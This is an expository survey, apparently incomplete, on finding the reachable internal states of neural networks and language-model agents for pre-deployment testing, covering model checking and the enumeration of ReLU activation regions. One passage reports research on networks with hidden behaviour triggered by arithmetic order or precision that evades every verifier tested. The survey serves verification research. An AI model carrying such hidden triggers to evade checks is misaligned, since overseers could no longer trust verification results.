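# Enumerating the Reachable Internal States of Neural Networks for Pre-Deployment Testing

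## What an internal state is and what it means to reach one

Engineers test a neural network before release by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. Each test takes the network, or the agent built on it, through only some of its possible internal configurations, and a failure may occur in one that the tests never reach. Reachability analysis is the part of computer science that works out which configurations a system can get into from a given start. Most of its methods were developed for circuits and programs. For neural networks, the relevant work is spread across formal verification, software testing, automata theory and research on language models.

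*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failure that depends on the state. A shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can call software tools, and its policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test case, a customer asks to return a camera, and the agent looks up the order and discloses its details without confirming the customer's identity. The lookup is a leak only in a state where no authentication has taken place, and a test suite in which every conversation began with authentication would never reach that state.

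### States, inputs and transitions

The internal state of a system is everything inside it that, together with future inputs, determines what it does next. An input is whatever arrives from outside at one step. A transition is one step from a state to a successor. In a deterministic system, the current state s and input x determine the successor s' through a function, s' = f(s, x). If chance is involved, the same s and x can have several successors. The starting states are those in which the system may begin. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed inputs can lead to it from a starting state, and the reachable set is the set of all reachable states.

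What a state must include depends on the transition rule. *A faster exact multiprocessor schedulability test for sporadic tasks* (Lindström, Geeraerts and Goossens, 2011) studies whether a computer with several processors can meet all its deadlines. It records two numbers for each task: the time until the task may next submit a job, and the processing time left on its current job. These numbers are enough for a scheduler whose decisions depend only on the active jobs. If the scheduler never interrupts a running job, its decisions also depend on which jobs were just running, so the state must include that too.

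### The state in four kinds of system

In a feed-forward network, data pass once through a chain of layers, and the state is the vector of activations (the numbers a layer's units output) at the current layer. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as y = f(Ax + b), where the matrix A holds the weights, b is a vector of offsets, and f is an activation function, often ReLU, which is max(0, z) for each component z. Each layer is one step. The network receives input only at the beginning, so the allowed inputs are the starting states, and the run ends after the last layer.

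One of Bollig's example networks takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden units with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). It outputs the first plus the second minus the third, which equals the larger of the two inputs. For the input (3, 2), the hidden state is (1, 2, 0) and the output is 3. The triple (0, 1, 1) also gives each hidden unit a value, but it is an unreachable state because no input makes both x₂ and −x₂ positive.

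A recurrent network reads a sequence and carries a hidden vector h, which is its state, from one item to the next. It starts with a vector h⁽⁰⁾, and at each step a layer computes the new h from the old h and the new input. Bollig suggests viewing such a network as an automaton with infinitely many states, which fits the definitions above.

The state of a language model is its context, meaning the prompt and everything generated since. The model predicts the next token (a unit of text, such as a word or part of one), appends it to the context and repeats. To avoid repeating work, it stores vectors called keys and values for every token so far in a KV cache, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. A model with 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value stores about 1.3 million numbers per token if each head keeps its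 own keys and values. But with fixed weights and a deterministic computation, the cache is a function of the tokens and contains no information that they lack. Magarshak (2026) states this as a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, which is a single-author preprint, though the lemma follows almost immediately from the architecture. The context is still the state when tokens are sampled randomly, because the randomness only affects which token is chosen, and that token is then added to the context.

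The determinism condition can fail in practice. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a floating-point sum depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs, so one context can have several slightly different caches, and an exact analysis would have to allow for all of them.

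For reachability, an agent's state is its context, memory and environment together. A common convention, described in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), treats the context as the whole state. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, adopts a version of this convention in which the state comprises the task instruction, the conversation so far, tool outputs and any files produced along the way. But two agents with identical contexts can face different databases, so the same tool call can break a rule in one case and not in the other. In the shop that Kamath and colleagues study, for example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Whether a refund breaks this rule depends on the order record in the shop's database, which may never appear in the conversation. Kamath and colleagues therefore include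 the stored variables of all the tools in their description of a running agent, along with the model's input and output. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) adds memory that persists from one task to the next and an environment with its own states and transitions.

### Searching one step at a time

The most direct way to find the reachable set is to start from the starting states and keep adding successors:

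R(0) = the starting states

R(k+1) = R(k) ∪ Succ(R(k))

Here Succ(R(k)) is the set of all states reachable from some state in R(k) by one transition on any allowed input. R(k) contains exactly the states reachable in at most k steps, and k is the depth bound of the search. Lindström and colleagues use this recurrence to look for missed deadlines. After each round, their algorithm stops and reports a failure state if R(k) contains one.

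It also stops if a round adds nothing, so that R(k+1) = R(k). Every successor of a known state is then already known, so further rounds cannot change the result. A system with N possible states must eventually reach this point, because each earlier round adds at least one state and there are only N to add. The difficulty is that N grows exponentially with the number of tasks in the scheduling problem, as it does with the size of most circuits and programs.

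In code, the search usually keeps two lists. *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code* (2020), on checking compiled programs, calls them Waiting, for states found but not yet explored, and Passed, for states already dealt with. The search ends when Waiting is empty. *Revisiting Assumptions Ordering in CAR-Based Model Checking* (2024) describes a backward search, which starts from the failure states and collects the states that can lead to them in one step, two steps and so on. If a starting state is among them, a failure state is reachable.

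Engineers often run out of time or memory while new states are still appearing. They then have a result for depth k, which covers every run of at most k steps but not what happens at step k + 1. A language model's context grows by a token at every step, so each round brings new states until the model stops writing or reaches its length limit.

### A network with one neuron

The difference between closing a search and cutting it off shows up already in a recurrent network with a single neuron. Let the hidden state be one number h, starting at 0, let each input x be either 0 or 1, and let the update be

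h' = ReLU(h/2 + x/2).

Since h and x are never negative, ReLU changes nothing here, and each step simply averages the old state with the new input. The first rounds of the search give:

| Depth bound k | States in R(k) | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8, 3/4, 7/8 | 8 |

In general, R(k) consists of exactly the 2ᵏ multiples of 1/2ᵏ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. To see why, suppose this holds for k and take any state j/2ᵏ, with j between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1. The input 0 leads to j/2ᵏ⁺¹, and the input 1 leads to (j + 2ᵏ)/2ᵏ⁺¹. As j runs through its values, the numerators in the first case run from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 and in the second from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Together they cover every multiple of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ below 1 once. The old states are among them, since j/2ᵏ equals 2j/2ᵏ⁺¹. Each round therefore doubles the count,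 which reaches 1,048,576 at depth 20. In exact arithmetic the search never stops finding new states, though rounding on a real computer changes this.

Bollig uses the same update in a proof about probabilistic automata and reads the state as a binary fraction. After the inputs u₁, …, uₖ, the state is 0.uₖ…u₁, with the latest input as the first digit. For example, the inputs 1, 1, 0 lead to 0.011, which is 3/8. The single number h therefore records all of the last k inputs, which is why such a small network has so many states.

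Suppose the system fails whenever h exceeds 0.999. The largest state at depth k is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is about 0.998 at depth 9 and 0.99902 at depth 10. A search to depth 9 checks all 512 states and finds no failure. At depth 10, exactly one of the 1,024 states is a failure, and only ten 1s in a row lead to it. A random test of ten inputs, each a fair coin flip, would reach it about once in a thousand tries.

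### Approximations and the errors they permit

When the exact reachable set is too hard to compute, one can approximate it. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, while an under-approximation contains only reachable states but may miss some. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) associates over-approximation with Hoare logic, which proves that every final state of a program satisfies a condition, and under-approximation with incorrectness logic, which proves that a bug can occur.

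For the one-neuron network, the interval from 0 to 1 is an over-approximation of the reachable set, and we can find it without enumerating states. The starting state lies in the interval, and if h is between 0 and 1, so is the average of h with 0 or with 1. "h is between 0 and 1" is therefore an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so h never reaches 2 at any depth. The general principle appears in *Software Model-Checking as Cyclic-Proof Search* (2021). The reachable set is the smallest set that contains the starting states and the successors of all its members. Any set that meets these two conditions contains the reachable set, so if it has no failure states, the system can't reach one.

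Relying on the interval can cause false alarms. The interval contains 1/3, which the network never reaches because 1/3 is not a multiple of any 1/2ᵏ. An engineer who used the interval to check that h is never 1/3 would get a warning about a failure that cannot happen, which verification researchers call a spurious counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the same effect in verifiers that over-approximate a network's outputs. Such a verifier may report an input as a violation when running the network on that input shows that it satisfies the specification.

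Under-approximation has the opposite weakness, which is that it can miss real failures. The set R(9) above contains only reachable states, so any failure in it would be real, but it leaves out the failure at depth 10. The states that a test suite visits are also an under-approximation, and they usually cover far less than R(k), which includes every reachable state up to depth k.

A method is sound if it never declares a property to hold when it does not, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Running the recurrence on a finite system until no new states appear is both sound and complete. The interval argument is sound but incomplete. It can prove that h is never 2, but it cannot determine whether h is ever 1/3. Soundness rules out missed failures, but a sound method that is incomplete may still raise false alarms or give no verdict.

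Papers use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently enough to cause confusion. Szász and colleagues define a complete verifier more weakly, as one that returns "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none is complete, even though that answer does not prove the property. Common short definitions of soundness also conflict. *FAME* (2026), on explaining network decisions, equates soundness with "no false positives", while *Outcome Logic* (2023) credits Hoare logic, which is sound in the same sense, with "no false negatives". They differ because a positive is a certificate of safety in *FAME* and a report of a bug in *Outcome Logic*. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, gives a rule that resolves this: an analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth, so one must first identify the claim.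 For example, a search to depth 9 is sound if the claim is "no failure within nine steps" but unsound if the claim is "no failure".

In theory, missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, false alarms cause no catastrophes in themselves, but in practice they can be almost as bad as missed failures, and developers of analysis tools can tolerate almost none. This seems right for pre-deployment testing, where someone has to investigate every alarm.

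Soundness is also relative to the system analysed. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered only by particular features of the hardware or software, such as the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these attacks, including those whose bounds are correct for the network as a mathematical function.

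## How hardware and software engineers enumerate states

The recurrence R(k+1) = R(k) ∪ Succ(R(k)) finds every reachable state of any finite system, but a circuit with 100 one-bit registers can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. Engineers have therefore developed ways to run or replace the search without visiting states one at a time. These methods belong to model checking, the field concerned with automatically checking whether a finite-state model satisfies a stated property. Each technique relies on some feature of circuits or programs and works badly without it.

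### Storing every state

SPIN, a tool that Gerard Holzmann and others began writing at Bell Labs in 1980, checks models of software in which several processes run at once. For each model, it generates a C program that runs the step-by-step search, keeps a table of visited states, and explores only successors that are not yet in the table. This saves work because states are discrete and recur. Two runs that reach the same state have the same possible futures, so the search needs to explore those futures only once.

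The table also limits the method. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, put the limit of the explicit searches published by then at about 10⁸ reachable states. SPIN can save memory by storing one bit per state, at a position computed by hashing the state. If two states share a position, the search skips the second one and any states reachable only through it. The search then under-approximates the set of reachable states, so finding no failure no longer proves that there is none.

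### Skipping equivalent orders

Suppose ten processes each take one step that doesn't affect the others. The steps can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and all end in the same state. A search that follows a single order visits only 11 states. Partial-order reduction uses this to visit fewer states, exploring only some of the available actions at each one.

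The omitted actions must not interact with the chosen ones, and the skipped intermediate states must not affect the property under test. The search must also avoid postponing an action forever while going around a cycle. Tools usually estimate from the program text which actions are independent. The method depends on actions happening in varying orders, so it doesn't help with circuits whose parts all change on the same clock tick, as Burch and colleagues note.

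### Representing sets by formulas

Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a Boolean formula that is true of exactly those states. For example, the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) describes 7 of the 16 possible values of four bits. Burch and colleagues represent such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph in which each node tests one bit and branches on its value, and identical parts are merged. With the bits in the order a, b, c, d, this formula needs four nodes.

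To take one step of the search, let T(s, s') be the formula that is true when some allowed input leads from s to s'. The successors of a set R are then the states s' that satisfy

∃s. R(s) ∧ T(s, s').

An algorithm removes the bits of s one at a time, replacing "there is a v such that f" by "f with v = 0, or f with v = 1". It adds the result to R and repeats until R stops changing. For a fixed order of bits, each Boolean function has exactly one BDD, so checking whether R(k+1) = R(k) takes constant time, however many states the two sets contain.

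Burch and colleagues tested the method on processor pipelines with four registers. A version with 12 bits per register had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states, but the BDD for T grew only linearly with the number of bits, because a fixed number of signals, such as the carry in an addition, pass from one bit position to the next. An eight-bit version that computed only exclusive-or needed 42,000 nodes and about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

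Adding multiplication to the pipeline would have quickly made the BDDs unmanageable, since multiplication passes much more information between bit positions. A BDD's size also depends on the order of the bits. For the formula (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (a₁₀ ∧ b₁₀), the BDD has 20 nodes if each a comes just before its b, but 2,046 if all the a's come first.

### Searching to a fixed depth

In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed a method that never builds the reachable set. Bounded model checking asks whether some run of at most k steps contains a failure, and it puts the question in one formula:

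Start(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Fail(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Fail(sₖ))

Each s is a block of Boolean variables for the state at that step. A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a failing run state by state. If none exist, no run of up to k steps fails. Engineers increase k from 0, so the first failing run they find is the shortest possible. The transition rule must fit in a compact formula, because the solver receives k copies of it.

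Sometimes a system fails because an expected event never happens, and no single state shows this kind of failure. In an example from Biere and colleagues, a three-bit shift register should be empty after three shifts, but a design error feeds in 1s instead of 0s. They add a transition from the last state of a finite path back to an earlier one, so that the path represents an endless run. With k = 2, the solver can return a run in which all three bits stay at 1 forever.

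They also compared the two approaches on a 16-bit multiplier, checking each of its 16 output bits separately. The better of two BDD-based checkers finished eight bits before running out of memory at one gigabyte. A SAT-based prover finished all 16 in about 18 minutes and used at most 5 megabytes. They deliberately chose circuits on which BDDs were known to do badly, so this doesn't show that SAT is better in general.

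### When a bounded search becomes a proof

For another circuit, which shares a resource among several users, Biere and colleagues could report only that there was no counterexample of length 5 or 10, because they had no bound on how long a counterexample might be. When a single state is enough to show a failure, one such bound is the diameter. This is the smallest d such that any state reachable from another can be reached from it in at most d steps, so a search to depth d covers every reachable state.

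The diameter is hard to compute because one has to show that for every path there exists a short path between the same two states, and a SAT solver does not directly handle this mixture of "for every" and "there exists". Biere and colleagues therefore also define the recurrence diameter, which is essentially the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. A solver can check it directly, but it may be far too large to use. For example, if every state can follow every other, the diameter is 1, but a path can visit all the states before repeating one.

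K-induction often gives a proof at a smaller depth. It has two parts, each of which is a question for a SAT solver:

1. No run from a starting state fails within its first k states.
2. No sequence of k consecutive good states, reachable or not, leads to a failure at the next step.

If both hold, no reachable state is a failure. With k = 1, this amounts to showing that "no failure" is itself an invariant.

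For example, a three-bit counter might count from 0 to 4 and then return to 0. Of its unused values, 5 leads to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 to 0, and 7 is the failure state. With k = 1 the proof fails, because 6 is a good state that leads to 7. With k = 2 it fails because 5 and 6 are two good states in a row that lead to 7. With k = 3 it succeeds, because no state leads to 5 and so no three good states in a row end at 6. The proof also needs the first three states of the real run to be good, and 0, 1 and 2 are.

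If the counter could pause at 5, the proof would fail for every k because of the sequence 5, 5, …, 5, 6. Requiring all the states in the sequence to be different fixes this. On a finite system, the method then always reaches an answer, because no sequence of different states can be longer than the number of states.

### Grouping states and splitting the groups

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) works on a smaller model, in which groups of states take the place of single ones. One group leads to another if any state in the first leads to any state in the second. The small model therefore allows every run of the real system and possibly some extra ones, which makes it an over-approximation. The procedure is a loop:

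1. Abstract: divide the states into a few groups.
2. Check: search the small model for a path to a failure. If there is none, the real system is safe.
3. Test: try to follow the path in the real system. If this works, the failure is real.
4. Refine: if it doesn't work, the counterexample is spurious. Split a group so that this path disappears, and check again.

For the counter without the pause, CEGAR might begin with the groups {0, …, 6} and {7}. The small model has a path from the first group to the second because 6 leads to 7, but this path is spurious because the real counter goes from 0 to 1. Splitting off 6 leaves a spurious path through 5 and 6, which is removed by also splitting off 5. The group {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} now leads only to itself, which proves that the counter never reaches 7. This proof does not require distinguishing the five reachable states. CEGAR works well when the property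 depends on only a few facts about the state, as it does here.

In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar loop on ordinary software. Their system checks one function at a time, so each function needs a contract that specifies the conditions its callers must meet. Programmers often haven't written these contracts, so language-model agents propose them and a bounded model checker tests them.

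In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory, and the agent first proposes a contract that requires only a non-null memory address. The checker finds a violation when fewer than four bytes are available. No caller in the program supplies so few, so the agent strengthens the contract to require four readable bytes, and the function passes. The checker can then analyse the callers using the contract in place of the function's code. An outside caller that supplies a shorter buffer could still cause the error, so the result depends on which inputs are allowed.

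### What Intel replaced

The execution cluster of an Intel Core i7 carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary operations into which the processor breaks its instructions. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs, and simulation can test only a tiny fraction of these pairs. Before the chip was built, a simulation of the full design ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished processor.

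Chip designers usually rely on coverage-driven testing, in which they list the situations that seem interesting and run random inputs until most of those situations have occurred. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that Intel replaced this method with formal verification for the execution cluster, though it still used simulation for early design work and some stress testing. The project took about 20 person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been.

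The engineers ran the circuit model with formulas in place of bits, so that one run covered all input values, and compared the results with a written specification of each microinstruction. Each run began from an unconstrained state, which allowed for states that the circuit never enters, where an instruction might go wrong. To exclude these, the engineers wrote an invariant by hand, with roughly 800 parts, and proved that every step preserves it. The invariant over-approximates the set of reachable states, which the engineers never enumerated. Kaivola and colleagues call finding such invariants "something of a black art".

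Three bugs escaped into the manufactured chip, the fewest of any cluster. One came from an incomplete specification and another from verification work that was not finished in time. The third was an error in a protocol that the cluster implemented correctly. Clusters differ in difficulty, so the comparison is weak evidence that formal verification beats testing. But Intel kept using the method, which Kama (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, calls standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects of the preceding two decades.

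### Testing chips in states they never enter

A correctly designed chip may still have a manufacturing defect. To find such defects quickly, designers link the chip's registers into a chain through which a tester can load any values directly. In a scan test, the tester loads a state, applies an input, lets the circuit run briefly and reads out the registers. The tester doesn't need to find a sequence of inputs that leads to the state, so the state may be one that normal operation never reaches.

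*On the Generation of Scan-Based Test Sets with Reachable States* (Pomeranz, 2004) gives an example with five states, where S₁ can't be reached from any of the other four. A defect changes the output on the transition from S₁ to S₂. A scan test that loads S₁ detects the defect and the factory rejects the chip, although the defect would never affect its normal operation. Even a chip with no defect can fail a timing test when the scan loads an unreachable state, because many more signals may switch at once than in normal use, and the extra current can slow the circuit.

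Pomeranz replaces the unreachable states in an existing set of tests with reachable ones. For each state in the set, a program simulates the circuit to search for a path to that target state, testing several random inputs at each step. It gives priority to inputs that lead to new states differing from the target in as few bits as possible. On a benchmark circuit with three state bits, the program reached five of the six target states. It didn't reach the sixth, 110, within 20 steps, so it substituted reachable states, starting with those that differ from 110 in one bit. The search can miss reachable states, but across the benchmark circuits the new tests detected practically all the faults that could matter in normal operation.

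Tests that use only reachable states miss some faults, so Pomeranz and Reddy (2009), in *Definition and generation of partially-functional broadside tests*, also allow states close to reachable ones. They found that this improved fault coverage while keeping switching close to that of tests that start from reachable states. The reachable set also depends on the starting states. Pomeranz counts a state as reachable only if the circuit can reach it from every state, because the circuit's state at power-on may be unknown. For a chip with a reset button, engineers must instead work out the set from the reset state, as *On reset based functional broadside tests* (2010) discusses. Activation steering, which adds a vector directly to a network's activations, also raises the question of whether normal inputs could produce the resulting state.

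### Which of these features neural networks have

| Feature | In a neural network | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete state | Only through rounding, except for a language model's context | The table of visited states |
| Written specification | For some narrow properties | Any check for failures, including CEGAR |
| Modular structure | Layers, but without documented interfaces | Checking each part separately |
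| Few variables per transition | In some kinds of layer | Small BDDs |
| Repeated states | Rarely | Merging runs, and a usable recurrence diameter |

On a real computer every network is a finite-state system, because its numbers have finitely many digits. This is little help in practice, because a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, roughly 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, and almost no two runs will produce the same one. Bounded model checking adapts to networks better than a table of states does, because the unrolled formula can contain a layer's equations over real numbers, provided the solver handles arithmetic as well as Boolean logic.

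Intel's engineers could start from two volumes of instruction descriptions. No comparable document exists for an image classifier, because no one can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that show a cat. Engineers can write narrower rules, such as the shop's rule that its agent must authenticate a customer first. Without a rule, they can compute the reachable states but cannot tell which are failures.

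The parts of a network also lack specifications. Sun and colleagues can infer a function's contract from its code and its callers, but engineers can't tell from a layer's weights what the next layer requires of its inputs. They can pass sets of states from layer to layer, but they can't verify each layer once against a contract and then ignore its contents. An agent's tools are more like ordinary functions, so checking them separately is more realistic.

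Burch and colleagues could keep their BDDs small because the pipelines they checked passed only a few signals between bit positions. This approach doesn't carry over to a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input. The attention layers of language models also multiply computed values together, and multiplication is the standard example of an operation without compact BDDs. Convolutional layers are closer to the circuits because each unit takes input from only a small patch of an image. Partial-order reduction would help little within a layer, since all the units update together, but it might help with an agent that runs several independent tools at once.

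A feed-forward network's run ends after its last layer, so a bounded search to that depth is a full proof if the solver can finish it, even if no state repeats. Recurrent networks and language models are harder because they can keep entering new states, as the one-neuron network did. When they do, a search never reaches a point where all the next states are ones it has already seen. An invariant can still work, as it did for that network, because its proof doesn't require any state to recur.

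## Listing the activation patterns of a feed-forward network

A ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), is on if z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for an input records which of the network's units are on. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so its activations fall into finitely many groups even though they vary continuously.

Once the pattern is fixed, each unit's value before activation is an affine function of the input x, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) write these values using a diagonal matrix D for each layer, which has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The values are z₁ = A₁x + b₁ in the first layer, z₂ = A₂D₁z₁ + b₂ in the second, and so on. An input has the pattern exactly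 when z > 0 for every unit that is on and z ≤ 0 for every unit that is off. These are n linear inequalities in x, so the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, the pattern's linear region.

Listing the activation patterns describes the reachable set exactly. For each pattern, the reachable hidden states are the image of a polyhedron under an affine map. The full reachable set is the union of these images over all patterns that occur.

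Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers has the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), so there are eight conceivable patterns. Two have the second and third units both on, which is impossible. Two have both off, which happens only when x₂ is exactly 0, so their regions are half-lines with no area. The other four cover the rest of the plane:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Region | Output |
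|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0 | x₁ |
| on | off | on | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ < 0 | x₁ |
| off | on | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > 0 | x₂ |
| off | off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ < 0 | x₂ |

In the first row, the reachable hidden states are all triples (a, b, 0) with a and b positive.

### Branching on one unit at a time

A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle large ones quickly. One could use it to test each of the 2ⁿ patterns for an input that produces it. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, point out that this takes exponential time in the number of units, and they traverse a tree instead. A search of this kind works as follows:

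1. Start with the inequalities that define the allowed inputs.
2. Take the next unit, finishing each layer before starting the one after it. The earlier layers are already decided, so the unit's z is an affine function of x.
3. Make two branches, one with z > 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
4. Run a linear program on each branch, and discard the branch if no input satisfies all its inequalities.
5. When every unit is decided, record the pattern and go back to a branch that is still open.

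Discarding a branch after i units removes 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ patterns. Every surviving branch contains at least one input, so it leads to at least one pattern that occurs. If R patterns occur, at most R branches survive at each level, and the search needs at most 2nR linear programs. The number of linear programs therefore depends on how many patterns occur rather than how many are conceivable.

Geometric path enumeration follows the same tree but also tracks the set of states that each branch can produce. The best-known tool is nnenum, which Stanley Bak described in 2021. It stores each set as a polyhedron of inputs together with an affine map, and at each unit it computes the range of z over the set. If z can change sign, the tool splits the set in two at z = 0. Otherwise, it leaves the set whole.

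For example, suppose Bollig's network only receives inputs with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first unit's z lies between 1 and 4, so that unit is always on. The second unit's z can have either sign, so the set splits at x₂ = 0. This split also determines whether the third unit is on, so only two paths remain. On the path where x₂ is positive, the hidden states fill a parallelogram with corners (2, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). nnenum also avoids some of the splits in larger networks by using over-approximations, which the next section explains.

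### Walking from region to region

Another method starts from one region and crosses its sides into the neighbouring ones. Reachable polyhedral marching (RPM), by Vincent and Schwager, works this way. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give a simple version:

1. Run the network on any input and put its pattern on a waiting list.
2. Take a pattern from the list and write down its n inequalities.
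3. Relax each inequality slightly in turn, and use a linear program to check whether this lets in any new points. If it does, the inequality forms a side of the region. If not, the other inequalities already imply it.
4. For each side, switch the corresponding unit to get the pattern of the region beyond it. Add this pattern to the list if it is new.

This is the same search with Waiting and Passed lists, but over regions instead of states. It ends because there are finitely many regions. It reaches all of them because they fill the whole input space, so there is always a path from the first region to any other that moves between regions by crossing their shared sides.

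Gaines and Bi prove that with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however many units the network has. In networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, they found about five million regions on average, but the two farthest apart were separated by only about 71 crossings between neighbouring regions.

Step 4 assumes that each side belongs to a single unit. Gaines and Bi exclude networks where this fails, since random weights produce them with probability zero. But Bollig's network is one of them, because its second and third units both switch at x₂ = 0. Each unit's inequality makes the other's look redundant, so a walk that starts at (3, 2) would not count that line as a side. It would list only the two regions above the line and miss the half of the plane below it.

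*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by switching together all the units that share a side. The paper needed a method for special cases because many boundaries pass through the origin in the networks it studies. RPM gave incorrect results on both networks of this kind in the paper's benchmark.

Their tool, also called Hyperlyve, combines the walk with a tree. It walks through the regions of the first layer, then walks through the regions of the second layer inside each of those, and so on. The regions it searches within don't overlap, so many processor cores can work at once without comparing lists. Hyperlyve accepts a new region only if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius above a small tolerance. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the search finds every region, but the proof doesn't account for the tolerance, which could make the tool drop a very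 thin region.

### Counting the regions

With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches along a line. Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, which mathematicians call general position. If there are already i lines, a new one crosses each of them once. The crossings cut it into i + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from one region, n units therefore give

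1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions.

For 100 units, this is 5,051, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. The branching search would find them with 333,500 linear programs.

With d inputs, the same argument gives C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Gaines and Bi's search found the predicted 2,517 regions for 16 units and four inputs. The number rises steeply with d, and 100 units with eight inputs give about 203 billion regions. If there are at least as many inputs as units, all 2ⁿ patterns occur. A layer of 100 units that reads a 784-pixel image therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, if the pixels can take any values.

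Depth can bring back exponential growth even with one input. The tent map

T(h) = ReLU(2h) − ReLU(4h − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as h goes from 1/2 to 1. Each half of the interval is stretched over the whole of it, so whatever function comes next appears twice, the second time reversed. Applying T twice gives four linear pieces, and applying it k times gives 2ᵏ. Joyce and Verschelde describe the same effect as a folding of the input space, an idea they credit to Montúfar and colleagues.

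Within the interval, ReLU(2h) is always on, so the pattern depends only on the second unit of each copy, which is on when the value reaching it exceeds 1/2. For example, three copies take the input 0.3 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4, and their second units are off, on and on. The only inputs that give this pattern are those strictly between 1/4 and 3/8. Twenty copies use 40 units and produce 1,048,576 pieces, while a single layer of 40 units with one input produces at most 41.

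The formula for one layer also gives an upper bound for deep networks. Within any region of the earlier layers, the next layer's m units switch along flat boundaries, so they split the region into at most C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) parts. For a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, multiplying the layers' bounds gives 6,885⁴, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ regions. But the networks of this size that Gaines and Bi trained had only about five million.

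Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that a large gap is typical. As Yarbrough and colleagues summarise the result, the expected number of regions for a network with random weights, d inputs and n units in total grows like nᵈ/d!. The number of layers doesn't appear in this expression. It gives only a rate of growth, but taken literally it comes close to what Gaines and Bi measured on networks trained to sort points into clusters:

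| Layers of 16 units | Inputs | Mean number of regions | nᵈ/d! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 42,243 | 43,691 |
| 3 | 4 | 223,000 | 221,184 |
| 4 | 4 | 624,000 | 699,051 |
| 2 | 5 | 269,000 | 279,620 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.78 million | 2.12 million |
| 4 | 5 | 5.03 million | 8.95 million |

A single layer with the same total number of units would also have roughly nᵈ/d! regions, so arranging the units in several layers did not increase the count in these networks. The growth seen in the tent map seems to need weights chosen to produce it. The connections between layers also affect the count. Joyce and Verschelde generated untrained networks with six layers of five units, which had 118 regions on average. Adding skip connections, which also feed a layer's output to a later layer, raised the average to 207.

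### Why the worst case is hard

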